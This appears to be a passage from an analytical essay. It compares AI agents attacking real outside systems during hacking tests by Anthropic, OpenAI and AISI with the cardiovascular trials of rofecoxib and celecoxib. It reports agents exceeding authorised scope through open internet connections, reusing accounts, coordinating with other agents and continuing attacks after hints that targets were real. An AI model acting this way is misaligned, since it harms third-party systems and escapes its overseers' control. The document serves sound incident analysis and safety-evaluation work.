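| Monitoring | Monitors of the models' reasoning not running on these tests | Mostly samples of logs, reviewed afterwards | General security monitoring only |
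| First to notice | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nobody before the review | AISI's security team, about three days after it began |

The routes differ, but the other links in the chain look much more alike. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents that did most of the damage had also used unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning.

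Another developer would therefore learn more by checking whether its own tests contain impossible tasks than by checking whether it uses the same package software. OpenAI's incident needed a route to the internet, but any route would have worked. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution before they run it. It also wants prompts to give instructions, such as not to use the internet, rather than claims about the environment that may be false.

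### Incidents with the same supplier

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, a wrong setting in Irregular's tests had left the internet connection open. The four incidents may be only one piece of evidence about how often test environments have wrong settings. They give more evidence about how Claude behaves once it has a connection, because they involved four different models.

Press accounts also link later incidents with Meta's and Google's models to Irregular's tests. The shared supplier makes a shared cause more likely but doesn't establish one. If Irregular used the same faulty default for every customer, the incidents share a cause. But Anthropic attributes its open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which might not recur with another customer. We would need Meta, Google or Irregular to explain how each connection came to be open before treating the incidents as having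 a single cause.

Counting incidents by developer is no more reliable than counting them by supplier, because "the OpenAI incident" can refer to different events with different causes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in both the Hugging Face and AISI incidents, and CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* also covers a report from a private testing company.

### Separating the model from the environment

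Every run in AISI's exercise had internet access, so access alone can't explain why only some runs went wrong. Comparing the models gives some idea of how much depended on the model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to this behaviour, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of their ten bad runs only about 1.7% of the time. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. It left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. The evidence that the two models differ is therefore weaker than it would be if the runs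 had been independent.

The zero incidents recorded for the other five models are even weaker evidence. If the 44 runs were split about equally among them, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

Simulations give better evidence of a difference. After its incidents, Anthropic built a fake version of a misconfigured exercise and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for both its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5. The exercise was the same, so the model clearly matters. But the simulated rates may not match those on the real internet.

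A model's environment also affects its behavior. In tests inside Anthropic's own sandboxes, its monitors found no model that broke out to reach outside systems. They did find wrong settings that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. AISI's instructions named the networks its agents could attack and several they could not, but OpenAI notes that AISI never told the agents how they could use the open internet. In OpenAI's follow-up test, running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

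A developer should therefore estimate separately how likely the model is to act harmfully and how much opportunity it has to do so. Mythos 5 acted against real targets in environments built by two different organisations, so Irregular's wrong setting can't be the whole explanation. But neither set of incidents could have happened as it did without an internet connection. If a developer uses Mythos 5 in a properly sealed environment, the model may still act harmfully, but the seal limits its opportunity to do harm. The developer's estimate of risk should therefore depend heavily on how sure it is that the environment is sealed.

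### Anthropic's argument that its case was different

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's. It had found them by searching its own records, and Claude had used an open connection instead of breaking out. Claude had also believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. Anthropic therefore thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic also said that its newest model had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

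If all this was right, OpenAI's failure should have worried Anthropic about its test environments but much less about Claude. How Anthropic found the incidents doesn't change this, because it doesn't show what caused them. The open connection is a real difference, but only in how the model reached real systems. The conclusion about Claude depends mostly on whether it honestly mistook those systems for simulated ones.

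Anthropic later tested that claim and withdrew it. Its researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted the model from points in the original log. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The researchers also gave single pieces of evidence from the log to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than the model had been during the incident.

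The newest model's decision to stop was also weak evidence. When researchers reran it from the same log, it usually kept attacking, so the original result may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Opus 4.7's behaviour partly fits the original account. It identified its target as a real company but took the company to be part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

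One other difference seemed to remain. OpenAI's agents had worked together and adopted one another's goals, while each of Anthropic's runs involved a single agent that didn't try to contact others. But AISI's agents did leave messages and accounts for later agents to find. The agents in Anthropic's runs may simply have lacked the opportunity to cooperate, so their behavior isn't a strong reason to think Claude would never do so.

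### Later searches

METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and that it would publish more detail. OpenAI's wider review found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but it did find a few cases in which models had entered accounts on other services with publicly exposed passwords or keys.

A first search that finds no incidents can still have missed one. Anthropic's July search missed an incident from January. If that had been the only incident, Anthropic would have announced in July that it had searched 141,006 runs and found nothing.

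METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to employees and to logs from outside the period in question. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report on Anthropic is separate work on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The report doesn't settle what caused the incidents.

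### Rofecoxib fails and researchers re-examine celecoxib

The second case has better data because researchers ran controlled trials. Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach, so drug companies developed COX-2 inhibitors, which mainly block COX-2. Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, and Pfizer sold celecoxib as Celebrex.

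The two drugs shared a specific suspected flaw. COX-2 helps the body make a substance that helps prevent blood clots, while COX-1 helps make one that promotes them. A drug that blocks only COX-2 might therefore increase clotting and cause heart attacks and strokes. Anthropic had no comparably specific cause to look for in July 2026.

The first warning came from VIGOR, a trial of rofecoxib published in 2000. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis had five times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, which would make rofecoxib look worse than it was. VIGOR couldn't test this explanation because it had no placebo group.

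APPROVe, a later trial, did have a placebo group. It tested whether rofecoxib could stop adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer, from returning. Among its 2,586 participants, 46 people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or other clot-related events, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Two trials of celecoxib, APC and PreSAP, had similar designs and were already under way. *Colorectal Cancer Chemoprevention*, a review of drugs for preventing bowel cancer, says that researchers examined the safety data from both because of APPROVe's safety results. APC had divided 2,035 people into three groups of roughly 680. Seven people in the placebo group had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, compared with 16 on the lower dose and 23 on the higher dose. *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs in Colorectal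 Cancer Chemoprevention* reports that the researchers stopped the treatment in December 2004, before the planned three years were up.

The table shows the risk of cardiovascular events on each drug, divided by the risk in the comparison group. The trials defined these events in slightly different ways.

| Trial | Participants | Drug and daily dose | Comparison | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
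| CLASS, 2000 | About 8,000 with arthritis | Celecoxib, 800 mg | Ibuprofen or diclofenac | No significant difference |
| APPROVe, 2004 | 2,586 with past adenomas | Rofecoxib, 25 mg | Placebo | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |
| APC, lower dose | 2,035 with past adenomas, in three groups | Celecoxib, 400 mg | Placebo | 2.3 (0.9 to 5.5) |
| APC, higher dose | Same trial | Celecoxib, 800 mg | Placebo | 3.4 (1.4 to 7.8) |
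| PreSAP | 1,561 with past adenomas | Celecoxib, 400 mg | Placebo | 1.30 (0.65 to 2.62) |
| PRECISION, 2016 | 24,081 with arthritis and raised cardiovascular risk | Celecoxib, about 209 mg on average | Naproxen | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.13) |
| PRECISION, 2016 | Same trial | Celecoxib, about 209 mg on average | Ibuprofen | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.04) |

The PreSAP figures come from *Protective Effects of Long-Term Usage of Cyclo-Oxygenase-2 Inhibitors on Colorectal Cancer*, a review of COX-2 inhibitors in people at high risk of the disease.

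### What CLASS could have shown

Before 2004, Pfizer could cite CLASS, which used the same high dose as APC and found no significant difference in cardiovascular events. But its published results covered only six months of treatment. It also compared celecoxib with ibuprofen and diclofenac rather than a placebo, so finding no significant difference was reassuring only if those two drugs were safe for the heart.

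They may not have been. In 2013, a large pooled analysis of trials estimated that diclofenac raises the rate of major vascular events by about 41%. It estimated a 44% increase for ibuprofen, though with much more uncertainty.

Suppose that celecoxib raises the risk of cardiovascular events by 60% if it is harmful, and that CLASS recorded 50 such events on celecoxib and 50 on the older drugs. The observed ratio is 1, and its logarithm has a standard error of about √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2.

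- If the older drugs were harmless, CLASS should have found a ratio of about 1.6 if celecoxib was harmful and 1 if it was safe. A result of 1 then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.06, which is strong evidence that celecoxib is safe.
- If the older drugs each raised the risk by 40%, the expected ratios are 1.6 ÷ 1.4, or 1.14, if celecoxib was harmful and 1 ÷ 1.4, or 0.71, if it was safe. A result of 1 then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, so it is evidence that celecoxib is *harmful*.

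The same clean result could therefore more than triple the odds of harm or cut them to about a sixteenth. In CLASS, a safe drug should have done better than the two harmful drugs it was compared with, so finding no difference raised the odds that it was harmful. AI developers can likewise be wrong to treat a new model as safe because it fails no more often than an older model that nobody has checked.

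### How much of rofecoxib's risk carried over

APC's lower-dose group and PreSAP both tested 400 mg of celecoxib a day against placebo. The difference between their results is well within what chance could produce. Weighting each by its precision gives a combined relative risk of about 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.8. Rofecoxib raised the risk by 92%, so celecoxib's estimated excess risk at this dose was roughly two thirds of rofecoxib's. The interval includes both no excess risk and nearly twice rofecoxib's.

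Even without celecoxib's own trials, rofecoxib's failure was a good reason to look more closely at celecoxib, but what it implied about celecoxib's risk was far too uncertain to show that the drug was dangerous. Suppose an assessor was 95% sure that the two drugs' relative risks were within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. From APPROVe alone, the assessor would then have estimated celecoxib's relative risk at 1.9, with an interval from about 0.6 to 5.7.

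Adding APPROVe to the two celecoxib trials changes the combined estimate from 1.6 to 1.7 and narrows the interval to between about 1.0 and 2.7. The rofecoxib trial supplies only about a fifth of the information in that estimate. It mattered mainly because it led researchers to examine data that were much more informative about celecoxib. Trials of two other COX-2 inhibitors, parecoxib and valdecoxib, cited in a review of painkillers for osteoarthritis, also found increased risks. These trials strengthen the case for a shared flaw, but they can't show the size of celecoxib's effect.

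The dose mattered a great deal. The higher-dose group in APC had 3.4 times the placebo group's risk. At the much lower average dose in PRECISION, 2.3% of patients on celecoxib died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. The comparison with naproxen is more reassuring, because the 2013 analysis found no clear increase in vascular events on naproxen. The confidence interval in PRECISION suggests any extra risk from celecoxib over naproxen was probably below 13%.

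More than two thirds of the patients in PRECISION stopped taking their assigned drug, which tends to hide differences between drugs. Most patients on celecoxib also couldn't take more than 200 mg a day, while patients on the other two drugs could increase their doses. The trial is good evidence about moderate doses but little evidence about the doses in APC. The same flaw can cause serious harm at one dose and very little at another, which a single carry-over probability, s, would hide. In OpenAI's follow-up test, ordinary product settings made attacks much rarer, which suggests that AI models' behavior can also depend on how people use them.

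### Comparing the two cases

| | AI hacking tests | COX-2 inhibitors |
|---|---|---|
| Shared element | Capable models, similar tasks and weak monitoring | A way of acting on the body, with a suspected effect on clotting |
| Why the clean record was weak evidence | The failures were in logs that nobody had reviewed | CLASS was short and compared celecoxib with drugs that may have been harmful |
| What the look-back examined | Records of tests that Anthropic had already run | Safety data from trials that were still running |
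| What it found | Six runs in which Claude had entered real systems, and later a seventh | More cardiovascular events on celecoxib than on placebo |
| Immediate result | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and changed how it runs them | Researchers stopped the treatment in APC |

Rereading the records was enough for Anthropic because each bad run was visibly a failure. But some people in every drug trial would have had a heart attack anyway, and a patient's file doesn't show whether the drug caused it. Rereading CLASS would therefore have been much less useful than looking at APC, whose placebo group showed how many cardiovascular events to expect without celecoxib. For AI failures that also happen in ordinary systems, such as wrong medical advice, a developer will need a comparison group as well as a search of its logs.

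The look-backs also settled different questions. Anthropic could be certain that its models had entered real systems, but it is still investigating why. The researchers who examined APC had a plausible explanation from the start, but even with the trial's results they could estimate the size of the risk only within a wide range. A precise estimate for moderate doses took another twelve years.

These two cases can't be used to estimate how often a look-back succeeds, because both were included for having found something. A developer should be prepared for a result more like METR's initial scan or PreSAP's inconclusive result. But Anthropic identified the first three incidents within a day of starting its review, and a search that quick can be worth doing even if it usually finds nothing.
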